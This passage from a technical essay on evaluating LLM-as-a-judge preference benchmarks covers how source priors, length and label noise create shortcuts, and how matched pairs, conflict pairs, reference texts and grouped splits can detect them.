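| Fine-tuned, 16 frames and sound | 67.2 | 64.9 | 31.2 |
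| Fine-tuned, 8 frames, no sound | 67.0 | 65.0 | 27.4 |
| Fine-tuned to reason first, 8 frames | 59.7 | 58.9 | 41.5 |
| Prompted Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.3 | 64.8 | 36.5 |
| Prompted Qwen2.5-VL | 64.9 | 62.5 | 32.8 |
| Prompted LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 55.7 | 54.3 | 44.7 |

All figures are weighted F1 scores from Yang and colleagues.

Matching pairs on length removes most of the signal that the length probe relies on, and its score drops to 40.0. The generator probe and most of the judges lose at most two points. Matching on length does not control for source, so the judges' stable scores do not show that the benchmark is sound.

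This slice also offers a fairer test of whether the video helps. The text-only judge was the only one right on 38 of the 310 pairs, and the judge with frames and sound was the only one right on 37. These counts show no sign of a benefit, but they are compatible with a difference of about five points in either direction. The two judges also use different underlying models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the video. In *MER 2026*, Lian and colleagues argued that integrating video, sound and text is essential, because Qwen2.5-Omni did best among the competition's baselines. Qwen2.5-Omni's lead over Qwen2.5-VL, which has no sound, amounts to four of the 379 test pairs.

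Some datasets can't supply this slice. In the first version of EmoPrefer, a length probe and a generator probe each scored 79.7 on the 563 decided pairs. Only one pair is length-matched, and there are two generators, so the data can't show which of the two cues matters. In LMCA's first release, only 279 positions have two or more rated critiques, and few of those have a good spread of strong and weak ones, so any slice of its within-position pairs would be small.

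**Conflict pairs.** In these pairs, the label goes against the sources' record. A judge that relies on the record will therefore do badly, while one that ignores it has no particular reason to do so. Every fine-tuned judge scored below 50, which is roughly what a coin flip would score. The text-only judge picked the text favoured by the prior on 79.7% of the conflict pairs, the judges with video frames on 69% to 73%, and the judge that reasons first on 59%.

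This is stronger evidence than the matching totals because it shows how the judges behave when the cue and the label disagree. If their errors were unrelated to the source, we would not expect them to match the prior's predictions so consistently.

The text-only judge follows the prior more closely than the annotators do. If we treat weighted F1 as accuracy for a rough count, the judge picks the prior's favourite on almost nine in ten pairs, compared with 66% for the annotators. It goes against the prior on a little over 200 pairs and is right on about half of them. Random departures would be right only a third of the time, so the judge gets some information from the text beyond the win rates. But because its correct departures barely outnumber its mistaken ones, its overall accuracy is close to the prior's.

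A high score on conflict pairs isn't necessarily a good sign either. The judge that reasons before answering did best of the fine-tuned judges on these pairs, at 41.5, and worst overall, at 59.7. Replacing 45% of the direct-answer judge's decisions with coin flips would give roughly 60 overall and 38 on conflict pairs, so most of the apparent improvement could come from being more random. An improvement in judging quality should raise the conflict score without lowering the total. (Yang and colleagues also trained a debiased reward model, which belongs with the methods of correction.)

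### Judges that never saw a label

The last three judges in the table were only prompted, not trained on EmoPrefer's preferences, but their choices still matched the prior on most conflict pairs (64% for Qwen2.5-Omni, 67% for Qwen2.5-VL and 56% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video).

Yang and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5-Omni shares a stylistic preference with the annotators. This is plausible because people and language models may both favor fluent, detailed descriptions. But the result would look similar if some generators were more accurate and the judge could partly detect the difference. Either way, a builder can't assume that a prompted judge is free of a dataset's confounds just because it has never seen the dataset.

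Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened the tendency to follow the prior. After fine-tuning with 12 frames and sound, Qwen2.5-Omni's overall score rose from 64.3 to 66.8, but its score on conflict pairs fell from 36.5 to 27.5. The overall gain therefore came from pairs on which the label agrees with the prior, which the overall score alone would not have shown.

In the original benchmark paper, *EmoPrefer*, Lian and colleagues tested robustness by measuring how often a judge keeps its choice when the two descriptions are swapped. The test is useful because some judges depend heavily on order. When Yang and colleagues trained a judge with each pair in only one order, its weighted F1 was 79.7 in one order and 30.9 in the other. But the test can't detect a judge that always picks the better generator's text, because that judge would get a perfect score.

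### Shuffle and swap the sources

The remaining checks test whether the probe's score comes from something other than the sources' records, such as the uneven split between first and second positions.

Yang and colleagues randomly shuffled the pairs of generator names, so that each pair of descriptions got the names from some other pair, and then refitted the probe. Shuffling keeps the number of times each combination of generators occurs but breaks its connection with the labels. The generator probe's score fell from 65.5 to 47.3, averaged over five shuffles. Always picking the more common position scores 46.9, so almost all of the probe's advantage depended on having the right names.

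To compare the two kinds of feature, the researchers kept the length-and-generator probe unchanged and swapped only the two generator names in each test pair. The probe changed its choice on 45% of pairs, compared with 32% when they swapped only the lengths. The probe therefore depends more on the generator than on length, which matches their separate scores of 65.5 and 56.1.

Neither check shows what a language-model judge relies on or why the annotators chose as they did. A judge infers the generator from the wording of the texts, and swapping names in the generator column doesn't change that wording.

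### Wrong labels collect in conflict pairs

A conflict pair can arise because the source with the worse record wrote the better text, or because the annotator mislabeled an ordinary pair. Even a perfect judge will be marked wrong on the mislabeled pairs.

In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, true quality agrees with the source prior in 80, and 15% of the labels are wrong regardless of source.

| | Label right | Label wrong |
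|---|---|---|
| True quality agrees with the prior (80) | 68 | 12, conflict pairs |
| True quality goes against the prior (20) | 17, conflict pairs | 3 |

A judge that always identifies the better text matches 85 of the 100 labels. It matches 17 of the 29 labels on conflict pairs (59%) and 68 of the 71 on the other pairs (96%). Its accuracy differs by 37 points between the two groups even though it has no bias.

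More generally, let $a$ be the share of pairs in which true quality agrees with the prior and $e$ the share of wrong labels. If the errors are unrelated to the prior, a perfect judge's accuracy on conflict pairs is

$$\frac{(1-a)(1-e)}{(1-a)(1-e)+ae}.$$

This drops below 50% when $e$ exceeds $1-a$, which in the example means an error rate above 20%. So a score below 50% on conflict pairs doesn't establish a shortcut until we have some idea of how many labels are wrong. If annotators are themselves drawn to the favoured source's style, most of their mistakes will be outside the conflict pairs, and a perfect judge would score higher on the conflict pairs than the formula predicts.

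We need accuracies to compare this with EmoPrefer, because F1 scores can't be compared directly with 59%. A judge that follows the prior on a conflict pair is wrong, so its accuracy on these pairs is 100% minus the rate at which it follows the prior. Accuracy is 20% for the text-only judge, 27% to 31% for the judges with video frames, and 41% for the one that reasons first. The F1 scores are within a point of these accuracies.

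The label error rate is harder to estimate, because each pair in the audited version has a single annotator. For the first version, Lian and colleagues report that two annotators agreed about 69% of the time, excluding ties. If annotators err independently and equally often, that agreement implies that each is wrong on about 19% of pairs. With that error rate and a prior that matches 66% of the labels, a perfect judge would score about 58% on conflict pairs. An imperfect judge whose mistakes were random would score between 50% and 58%. The fine-tuned judges score well below that range, so label noise at this level explains only part of their poor results.

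A higher label error rate could explain more. If 30% of the labels were wrong and the prior matched true quality in 90% of pairs, the prior would match 66% of the labels. A perfect judge would then score 70% overall and about 21% on conflict pairs, close to the text-only judge's results. But two annotators with that error rate would agree only 58% of the time, less often than annotators did in the first version, though the audited version has different descriptions. The text-only judge is also unlikely to be nearly perfect at comparing descriptions with a video it can't see. The shortcut is the better explanation for that judge, but for the others, a second label on a few hundred of the pairs would make the evidence much stronger.

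Researchers who train models on biased data have the same difficulty telling wrong labels from examples that go against a misleading cue. Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, studied image classifiers whose training data had both a misleading cue and some wrong labels. Methods that counteract the cue put extra weight on hard examples, including those with wrong labels. Methods that remove wrong labels also discarded many valuable examples that go against the cue, because those are hard too. Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, adapted a standard technique for finding mislabelled examples to find the ones that conflict with a bias. Deleting every benchmark pair that a trained judge gets wrong could therefore remove the pairs that would have exposed the shortcut.

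More annotators per pair would help, but relabelling only the conflict pairs introduces a new distortion. In the invented example, it would correct 12 wrong labels but leave the 3 wrong labels that agree with the prior. The prior would then match 83 of the 100 labels, although it matches true quality in only 80 pairs. Also relabelling a random sample of the other pairs gives an estimate of how many of their labels are wrong.

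Another option is to keep only the pairs on which all annotators agree. If each annotator is wrong on 19% of pairs, three independent annotators who agree are wrong only about 1% of the time. For the competition's test set, Lian and colleagues started with 1,000 pairs and found consensus on 380, one of which was a tie. Pairs with consensus are likely to be the easier ones. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 78.7 on them without fine-tuning, compared with 64.3 on the single-annotator pairs, but that difference is little evidence of how well it would do on closely matched pairs.

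## Choosing the pivot: what to hold fixed when texts are paired

Every pair in the audited EmoPrefer data compares descriptions from two different generators, so the data can't show whether a judge can pick the better of two descriptions by the same generator. On same-generator pairs, knowing how often a generator's descriptions are preferred doesn't help a judge choose between them. A builder who is still deciding which texts to compare can include such pairs.

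The pivot is whatever stays fixed across a comparison. It can be an attribute both texts share, such as the prompt, author, source, posting date or length, or a single reference text that is compared with every other text.

Researchers have several words for a reference text that other texts are compared with. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) ranks candidate answers in a tournament where the top few after a first round become "pivots", and every other candidate is then compared with each pivot. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) call a fixed reference an "anchor" in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, and Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) call it a "baseline" in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. None of these words covers an attribute that the paired texts share, which a statistician would call a matching variable. "Pivot" can stand for both the shared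 attribute and the text used for comparison, with "reference text" for the latter only.

### What a shared attribute cancels

Suppose a judge's score for a text adds up its estimate of the text's quality, a bonus for the author and a bonus for length. The judge picks the text with the higher score, so only the difference matters:

$$r(x)-r(y)=\underbrace{q(x)-q(y)}_{\text{quality}}+\underbrace{\beta_{a(x)}-\beta_{a(y)}}_{\text{author}}+\underbrace{\gamma\,[L(x)-L(y)]}_{\text{length}}$$

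Here $q$ is the judge's estimate of quality, $\beta_{a(x)}$ is the bonus for the author of $x$, $L$ is length in words, and $\gamma$ is the bonus per word. If both texts have the same author, the author term is zero however large the bonus is, but the length term is unchanged.

The same cancellation happens in training. If the two texts in every training pair share an author, changing an author's bonus doesn't change the loss, so training doesn't push the judge to learn one. If the training set also includes cross-author pairs, the judge still learns the bonus from those. Preventing the shortcut therefore requires matched training pairs, though matched test pairs are enough to detect it.

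| Both texts share | Cue this cancels | Cues this leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or topic | Some subjects attract better writers or kinder raters | Author, human or machine origin, length, formatting, posting time |
| Author | The author's record, and habits found in all their texts | Topic, length, date, effort, a language model's help with some texts |
| Source, such as one website or one type of author | Differences in average quality between sources | Individual authors within the source, topic, length |
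| Posting date | Extra time to collect votes | Order within the day, the author's following, length |
| Length | "Pick the longer text" | Author, source, topic, formatting |

Matching on one attribute can leave a stronger cue untouched, as the length-matched EmoPrefer pairs did with the generator.

The cue also has to add the same amount to both texts' scores to cancel exactly. If a judge rewards jargon only when it recognises an expert's prose, as it might, two texts by that expert could still get different bonuses.

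The most tightly controlled pairs share both author and prompt. A language model can easily produce them by answering the same prompt many times, but people rarely write two critiques of the same position. Asking an author for one good critique and one deliberately bad one would create a new confound, since deliberately bad writing probably has a recognisable style. It would be safer to ask for several honest attempts and have raters judge how they differ in quality.

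### Two judges with the same score

In a hypothetical set of 400 pairs, 280 (70%) contain texts by different authors, and the text by the author with the better record wins in 75% of those. The other 120 pairs each contain two texts by the same author.

| Judge | 280 cross-author pairs | 120 same-author pairs | All 400 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the author with the better record, and guesses if there is only one author | 210 right (75%) | 60 right (50%) | 270 right (67.5%) |
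| Reads for quality, with some mistakes | 189 right (67.5%) | 81 right (67.5%) | 270 right (67.5%) |

The author rule scores $0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.675$, the same as the judge that reads the texts. Only the scores for each pivot distinguish the two. If the builder had dropped the same-author pairs for being too few, the author rule would have scored higher than the judge.

Many real judges will do some of both. A judge that follows the author's record when the two texts have different authors, and reads for quality otherwise, gets 75% and 67.5% on the two groups, or 72.75% overall. Its same-author score is evidence that it can assess quality, but it would still be wrong on every cross-author conflict pair. A benchmark builder therefore needs same-author pairs to measure what a judge can do without the cue, and conflict pairs to measure whether it ignores the cue when the cue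 is available.

A judge can score lower on same-author pairs without using a shortcut, because two texts by one author are usually closer in quality. For example, a judge with no author bias might pick the better text with probability $\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the gap in quality. If the typical gap is 1.2 between authors and 0.4 within an author, its accuracy drops from 77% on cross-author pairs to 60% on same-author pairs. Where raters have scored the texts, it is fairer to compare same-author and cross-author pairs with similar gaps in rating.

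A single accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of pairs it was measured on. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) formally treats an agreement score as a property of a model, a scoring rule and a distribution of pairs together. It splits RewardBench, a common test set for reward models, into subsets and finds that models tend to agree with the labels more on code than on adversarial, refusal and safety-related pairs.

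### Same author, same topic: tweets from 2014

In 2014, Chenhao Tan, Lillian Lee and Bo Pang used author-matched pairs to study how wording affects the spread of a message. On Twitter, a famous account or a popular topic can easily outweigh any effect of wording, so they looked for cases in which one account had tweeted the same link twice in different words, and checked which tweet got more retweets.

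People could answer this better than chance, though far from perfectly. The study's classifier did better than the average person. It also beat a strong competing method trained on tweets without these controls. The second result is more useful to a benchmark builder because it suggests that the competing method learned less about wording from uncontrolled data, as we would expect from the cancellation argument.

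This study is a natural experiment, so the researchers found the matched pairs and assigned nothing at random. An author might reword a tweet because the first version did badly, and followers might ignore a link they have already seen. The label is also a retweet count, so the study measures spread rather than quality.

### LMCA fixes the topic but not the author

In their first paper, Cooper and colleagues base their pairwise results on 856 pairs of critiques from 255 positions, and both critiques in a pair always address the same position.

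Pairing critiques of the same position removes differences between topics and probably also makes the labels less noisy. By default, raters saw the critiques of a position one after another. They sometimes disagreed about what a position meant, but that ambiguity is at least shared by both critiques in a pair.

But the author can still differ, so a judge could earn most of the credit on some positions by recognising machine prose, as in the earlier invented example with 83% accuracy. The next step is to use the dataset's source field to split the 856 pairs into human against human, model against model, and mixed. The first two groups would show how well a judge does when human or machine origin doesn't help, although the human pairs could still have different authors.

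### WritingPreferenceBench

Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to remove a different set of cues. They paired texts without obvious errors or large differences in length to test whether judges can recognise originality, style and emotional force. Their WritingPreferenceBench has 1,800 pairs of creative texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres from poetry to advertising.

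Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. Automatic screening removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores were at least one point apart, and the pair passed a check for confounds such as a large difference in length.

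The researchers tested two types of reward model and a group of prompted judges. A sequence-based reward model reads a text and outputs a number. A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it chooses.

| Type of judge | Models | Mean accuracy, both languages | Best single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-based reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 62.6% (English) |
| Generative reward models | 3 | 64.6% | 81.8% (English) |
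| Prompted language models | 14 | 53.9% | 68.7% (English) |

Ying and colleagues report a gap of 29 percentage points between 52.7% and 81.8%. But 52.7% is an average over four models and two languages, while 81.8% is the best model's score in one language. Averaging the generative models' individual results gives 64.6%, so the like-for-like gap is about 12 points. That is still sizeable, but it depends heavily on one model. The weakest of the three generative models scored 50.3% in Chinese and 56.8% in English.

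The results for the sequence-based models may also contain a copying error, because two of the four models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres and the same overall score of 46.8%. Correcting it could change the 52.7% figure.

The length matching is loose. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. Some very long texts raise the first average, but the medians also differ (about 960 and 790 words). I'd want to see a length probe's score on these pairs before calling length controlled.

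The pairing rule also doesn't hold the source fixed. With 20 models and five responses each, a prompt has 4,950 possible pairs before screening, and only 200 of them, or 4%, contain two responses from the same model. A ranker that has only learned which models tend to write better responses might therefore do well on the benchmark. Testing it on same-model pairs from the same pool of responses would be an easy way to check.

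### What a near-chance score after matching proves

A judge could score near 50% on matched pairs for at least four reasons other than having relied on the matched cue, though people often take such a score as proof of that reliance.

The new pairs may be harder for reasons unrelated to matching. Ying and colleagues contrast the 52.7% with scores of about 95% on RewardBench and attribute the drop to the missing error signals, but RewardBench also has different texts, tasks and annotators. To isolate the effect of matching, they would need to score the same judges on unmatched pairs from their own pool, including the responses that the screening removed.

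**The labels may be unpredictable.** If annotators' tastes are close to random, no judge can do well. The 81.8% result makes this unlikely for the English pairs, because something in the texts evidently predicts the labels. That something may not be literary quality, because the pairs control only loosely for length and source.

The judge may have a consistent preference that the annotators don't share. On English scriptwriting, 13 of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50%, and three of them scored 17.4%, so they weren't guessing independently. They probably favoured some property of the scripts that the annotators disliked. Averaging over genres hides this pattern.

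Swapping the order of the texts can distinguish guessing from a steady preference. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, assumes that a judge makes independent mistakes in the two orders. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, its two answers conflict on a fraction $2\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$ of pairs. A judge that guesses has $\epsilon = 1/2$, so its answers conflict on half the pairs. A judge with a steady but irrelevant preference can also score 50%, but its answers will rarely conflict.

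An average may hide large differences, and a small sample may produce them by chance. Ying and colleagues describe the sequence-based models as statistically indistinguishable from chance, but one of the four scored 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs, where guessing would nearly always score between 47% and 53%. They also treat a range from 18.2% to 81.8% across genres as a sign of severe instability. Both figures come from Chinese poetry, where the percentages fit 2 and 9 correct answers out of just 11 pairs. Guessing would produce a score at least that extreme, in either direction, about one time in 15, and the results cover 21 judges and eight genres, so some extreme scores could arise by chance.

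When paired texts are matched exactly on a cue, that cue alone can't produce a score well above chance. A judge that scores that high must be using something else, which may be quality or another confound.

### The price of matching

Matching discards most possible pairs, and those that remain tend to be closer in quality, which makes their labels noisier. Suppose each rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ratings put two texts in the wrong order about 2% of the time if their true gap is 0.3, and 24% of the time if it is 0.1. A judge that picks the truly better text 70% of the time would match only about 60% of the labels on pairs with the 0.1 gap.

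So a builder often has to tell 60% from 50%. The number of independent pairs needed for this is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.25}+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2,$$

where $p$ is the judge's true accuracy. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| True accuracy | Pairs needed, two-sided test | Pairs needed, one-sided test |
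|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 617 |
| 60% | 194 | 153 |
| 65% | 85 | 67 |
| 70% | 47 | 37 |

The one-sided figures match those Don-Yehiya and colleagues give for comparing two models. A two-sided test is better for matched pairs, because a judge can score below 50% when a leftover cue favors the wrong text, as on the English scripts. If only 30% of a benchmark's pairs share an author, it needs about 650 pairs to include 194 same-author pairs.

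These numbers hold only if the pairs are independent, and pairs that share a text aren't. Five critiques by one author make ten pairs, but a judge that misreads one critique can get as many as four of the ten wrong. A standard approximation multiplies the required number of pairs by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of pairs in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group. With ten pairs per group and a correlation of just 0.1, the required number rises from 194 to 369.

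When computing a confidence interval, a builder can resample whole positions or whole authors instead of single pairs. This matters a lot if one contributor wrote most of the same-author pairs, because hundreds of pairs by one person provide little evidence about how the judge handles anyone else's writing.

### Comparing every text with one reference

Benchmarks use the reference-text design mainly to save money. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) compares each model's answers to 500 prompts with those of one strong model, such as GPT-4-0314, and judges each pair twice, once in each order. Adding a model to the ranking therefore takes 1,000 judgments, however many models are already there. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ranked 22 models on 750 prompts, which took 16,500 comparisons per reference model and 173,250 for all possible pairs of models.

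Pairing every text with the same reference text cancels none of the cues in the other texts. In the formula above, the author term becomes $\beta_{a(x)}-\beta_{\text{ref}}$. Although $\beta_{\text{ref}}$ is constant, the bonus for the author of $x$ still varies from text to text, and so does the bonus for length. If a judge overrates long texts, long texts will beat the reference too often.

The design can also add its own shortcut. If the reference wins 80% of the training pairs, a fine-tuned judge can reach 80% accuracy on them by learning to recognise the reference and always picking it, without reading the other text. Recognising the reference is trivial if it is always the same text, and not much harder if it is always by the same author. If it also always comes first, the judge needs only the position. A reference that usually loses is just as bad, since the judge can learn to reject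 it.

If the reference wins about half its comparisons, recognizing it is not enough alone to predict the winner. Such a reference also makes the comparisons more informative, because when a reference beats two models by a similar margin on a prompt, the result doesn't help to rank them. In the experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the strongest model, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. With o3 as the reference, only 45% of comparisons helped to separate a pair of models, compared with 61% for the mid-ranking o3 Mini.

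### Changing the reference

A benchmark builder can test whether a ranking depends on the reference by swapping in other references. The replacements should vary in author, style and quality, preferably one at a time, to help identify what caused any change in the ranking. Measuring accuracy on the new pairs normally requires new human labels. In a dataset like LMCA, though, any critique can serve as the reference for its position, because the existing ratings supply the labels.

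A judge that has learned "pick the reference" would drop from 80% accuracy to about 50% on this test if the unfamiliar reference wins half its pairs. The builder can also look at the 20% of original pairs that the original reference lost, which are conflict pairs for this shortcut.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran the largest version of the ranking test, using each of 22 models as the reference in turn and comparing the resulting ranking with the one from all possible pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, 5 of the 231 pairs of models were ordered differently when Gemma 3 27B was the reference, and 21 were when o3 was. Both very strong and very weak references gave worse rankings than mid-strength ones, and on average the choice of reference mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Using more prompts improved the rankings for most references, but not for o3.

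The experiment used prompted judges to compare whole models, so it doesn't show how often a fine-tuned judge learns to recognise its reference. A stable ranking can also be wrong. Even when DeepSeek-V3 compared all possible pairs, it put about a quarter of model pairs in the opposite order to user votes on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots.

A ranking can also shift without any shortcut, because some judges are non-transitive, meaning they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu and colleagues tested two older judges for this on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo was non-transitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, with the highest rate when the three models being compared were similar in ability. GPT-3.5-Turbo was non-transitive on 21% to 23%. Position bias was part of the cause, but GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles when the order of the texts didn't affect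 its choices.

These inconsistencies mostly averaged out over the whole set of instructions, and no cycles remained in the overall comparisons between models. But when Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models as the reference in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Comparing all the models with one another and fitting a Bradley-Terry model gave a ranking slightly closer to people's votes.

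A builder therefore needs to know how much a ranking normally moves. The natural comparison is the same language model before fine-tuning, tested with the same references. If its ranking moves as much as the fine-tuned judge's, the movement is not evidence that the judge learned a shortcut from the benchmark.

Judges that score each text separately need a different version of the test. Their preferences are always transitive, and changing the reference can't alter the order in which they rank the other texts, so they will pass a test of whether that order holds even if they give one author a huge bonus. For these judges, the useful measure is accuracy on pairs with the new references.

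Using several references from the start avoids depending on one. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a design that compares each new model with several reference models, and also compares the reference models with one another to show how strongly the judge's preferences track known differences in ability. The design holds correctness fixed by keeping a pair only when both models answered the question correctly. But the judge has to say which answer came from the more capable model, so it could still do well by recognising the models by their style.

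## Testing on authors, sources and datasets the model has not seen

A judge can't use an author's record to choose between two texts by the same author, but many datasets have too few such pairs for a reliable test. A builder can instead keep some authors out of training. The judge can't have learned those authors' records, so its score on their texts must come from something else.

A grouped split puts all texts that share an author, source or prompt in either the training set or the test set.

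### How a shared text leaks across a random split

Suppose a position has four critiques, A, B, C and D, in order from best to worst. A random split puts the pairs A–B, B–C and C–D in the training set and A–C, A–D and B–D in the test set, so no pair is in both. But any scores that fit the three training results must rank the critiques A, B, C, D, and that order gets every test pair right. A judge could therefore get them all right by memorising a score for each text, even if the texts were random strings ranked by lottery.

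Most random splits leak in this way to some degree. If 80% of the pairs go to training, each text in a test pair has a 96% chance of also being in a training pair, because it belongs to two other pairs.

The remedy is to split the data before forming pairs. *A Vision-language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (2026) does this for medical images. It assigns each patient to one side of the split, then pairs only images from the same side.

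When the pairs already exist, a builder can merge linked items into groups and keep each group on one side of the split. *Data leakage in cross-modal retrieval training* (2023) does this for duplicate sound recordings, merging any two groups that share a recording. The method works for prompts, because both texts in a pair usually answer the same prompt. It rarely works for authors, because every cross-author pair links two authors, and merging soon puts nearly all authors in a single group.

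The builder then has to set aside pairs whose two texts fall on different sides of the split, and there can be many of them. EmoPrefer's seven generators form 21 combinations of two. Holding out two generators leaves 10 combinations for training and 1 for testing, while the other 10 combine a held-out generator with one used in training. Repeating this for all 21 choices of held-out generators would test every pair once, but each judge would train on only about half the data.

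A grouped split also has to keep old texts on the same side when the dataset is updated. Datasets such as LMCA grow between releases, and reshuffling a larger dataset, even with the same random seed, can move old test texts into training. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) avoids this by computing a fixed number, called a hash, from the name of each prompt, magazine or other unit, and using it to assign the unit to one side of the split. The paper also treats confounds and leakage as separate problems. In one of its datasets, balancing the topics removed a topic confound but not the leakage.

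These tests require a record of where each text came from. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of 128 time-series datasets, found that the test set was not independent of the training set in 41 of them. Another 65 lacked the information needed to check for shared sources.

### Choosing what to hold out

Which unit to hold out depends on the claim. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* distinguishes between recognising a type of movement in people the model has never seen, which requires putting all of each person's recordings in either the training set or the test set, and re-identifying a known person, which requires testing on new recordings of the same people. Similarly, a judge that will only rank new critiques by six regular contributors should be tested on new critiques by those six, though most benchmark builders want to make a broader claim.

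| Held out of training | No longer useful | Still useful |
|---|---|---|
| Individual texts | Memorised scores | Everything the new texts share with the old ones |
| Prompts | What good answers to one prompt tend to mention | Author, source, length, formatting |
| Authors | An author's record and personal habits | Machine style, a website's house style, length |
| One website or language model | That source's record | Habits of similar sources, length |
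| A whole dataset | Cues peculiar to that dataset | Cues common to both datasets |

The fourth row is the easiest to misread. Suppose a benchmark compares human critiques with critiques by five language models, and the human critique wins 80% of the time. The builder holds out one model and some of the people for testing. A judge that has learned to reject machine-sounding prose will still score about 80% on pairs that compare the held-out model's critiques with the held-out people's, because the five models sound alike. To remove this cue, the builder needs pairs in which both critiques are human or both are machine-written.

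Singh and colleagues tested fine-tuned judges on unseen questions and unseen sources. All the judges did at least somewhat worse on questions that were not in their training data. Most also did poorly on responses from language models newer than those in their training data, but relatively well on responses from older models. If the judges had relied only on recognising familiar models, they should have done poorly on the older ones too. This suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the newer responses themselves, which may be better and harder to tell apart.

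### Which of two cues does fine-tuning pick up?

If strong critiques are also the formal ones in the training data, a judge could learn either property. Researchers studied this choice in 2026 by giving each text two binary features, such as language and content. They trained a classifier on only one diagonal of the resulting grid:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, label X | Test |
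| English | Test | Training, label Y |

"X means Spanish" and "X means code" both fit the training data perfectly. The two test cells show which rule the model learned, much as conflict pairs do in a ranking benchmark. The fine-tuned model had learned the rule based on language, so it grouped Spanish prose with Spanish code.

The researchers built 663 such grids from 37 features, including formal register, hedging, jargon, sycophancy and lying. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on each grid twice, once per diagonal. For features $f$ and $g$, they measured the average log-odds, over the two test cells, that the classifier followed $f$. (Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and 2.2 means 90%.) This margin turned out to be roughly a difference between two numbers, one for each feature:

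$$d(f,g)\approx s_f-s_g$$

They call $s_f$ the strength of the feature, and it plays the same role as a text's score in the Bradley-Terry model. When they left out a pair of features and estimated the strengths from the other pairs, the strengths predicted that pair's winner 92.4% of the time.

The strongest features included those that appear in nearly every word, such as language or spelling with digits in place of letters, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest. Exaggerating the weaker feature, such as by making every sentence an outrageous lie, shifted the fine-tuned classifiers' log-odds by only 3.7, compared with a margin of 10 to 30 in clear-cut contests.

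Soundness of argument was not one of the 37 features. It is probably more like lying than digit spelling, because a reader has to understand the text to notice it. If so, when soundness and an author's prose style are correlated, a judge is more likely to learn the style. This imbalance may be smaller in larger models. With Qwen3.6-27B, the model behind the judge trained on LMCA, all the safety-related features became stronger, harmfulness most of all.

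The researchers also trained activation probes, which are simple linear classifiers that read a language model's internal activations without changing the model. Unlike content-blind probes, these depend on the text. They mostly followed whichever feature shifted the average activations more. Fine-tuned models were much more sensitive than the probes to small marks, such as a single planted string, and the two methods' rankings of the features had a correlation of only 0.63. A builder who finds little trace of authorship with an activation probe therefore can't assume that a fine-tuned judge will ignore authorship.

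When the prompt named the intended feature, fine-tuned models usually moved towards using it, but the probes barely changed. The effect on fine-tuned models is a reason to include the rating rubric in a judge's training prompt, although the instruction did not always work.

It also helped to train on counterexamples, texts on which the two features disagree and the label follows the intended one. These are the equivalent of conflict pairs in the training set. Their number mattered, not their share of the data, so 400 conflict pairs among 2,000 should help more than 20 among 100. In another test, the researchers added a whole third cell of the grid to the training set. The classifier then got the fourth cell right in 69% of grids, but failed systematically when the unwanted feature was stronger by more than about 12.7.

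Real benchmarks are less extreme than these grids, because a confound that predicts 80% of the labels already has counterexamples in the data. The order of features by strength can also change. The model learned mood when the confident texts were happy, but confidence when they were sad. Most of the experiments involved classifying single texts, although a smaller check with reward models, trained on preferences in which quality and style went together, gave the same order of features. An AI system did most of the coding, without detailed human review. The lead researcher thought the overall story was about 80% likely to be right, and that at least one conclusion was probably wrong.

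### Does the training method matter?

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of training Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of a good and a bad answer, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single answers marked good or bad. The researchers planted a misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training data, then measured accuracy on ordinary questions.

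| Planted pattern | SFT, 10% → 90% | KTO, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions: the good answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.7 → 20.0 | 30.9 → 28.4 |
| Reading questions: the answer is always late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.2 → 29.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 |
| Reading questions: good answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 30.4 → 31.7 | 31.1 → 30.2 |
| Arithmetic: good answers contain a certain word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 80.2 → 80.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 |
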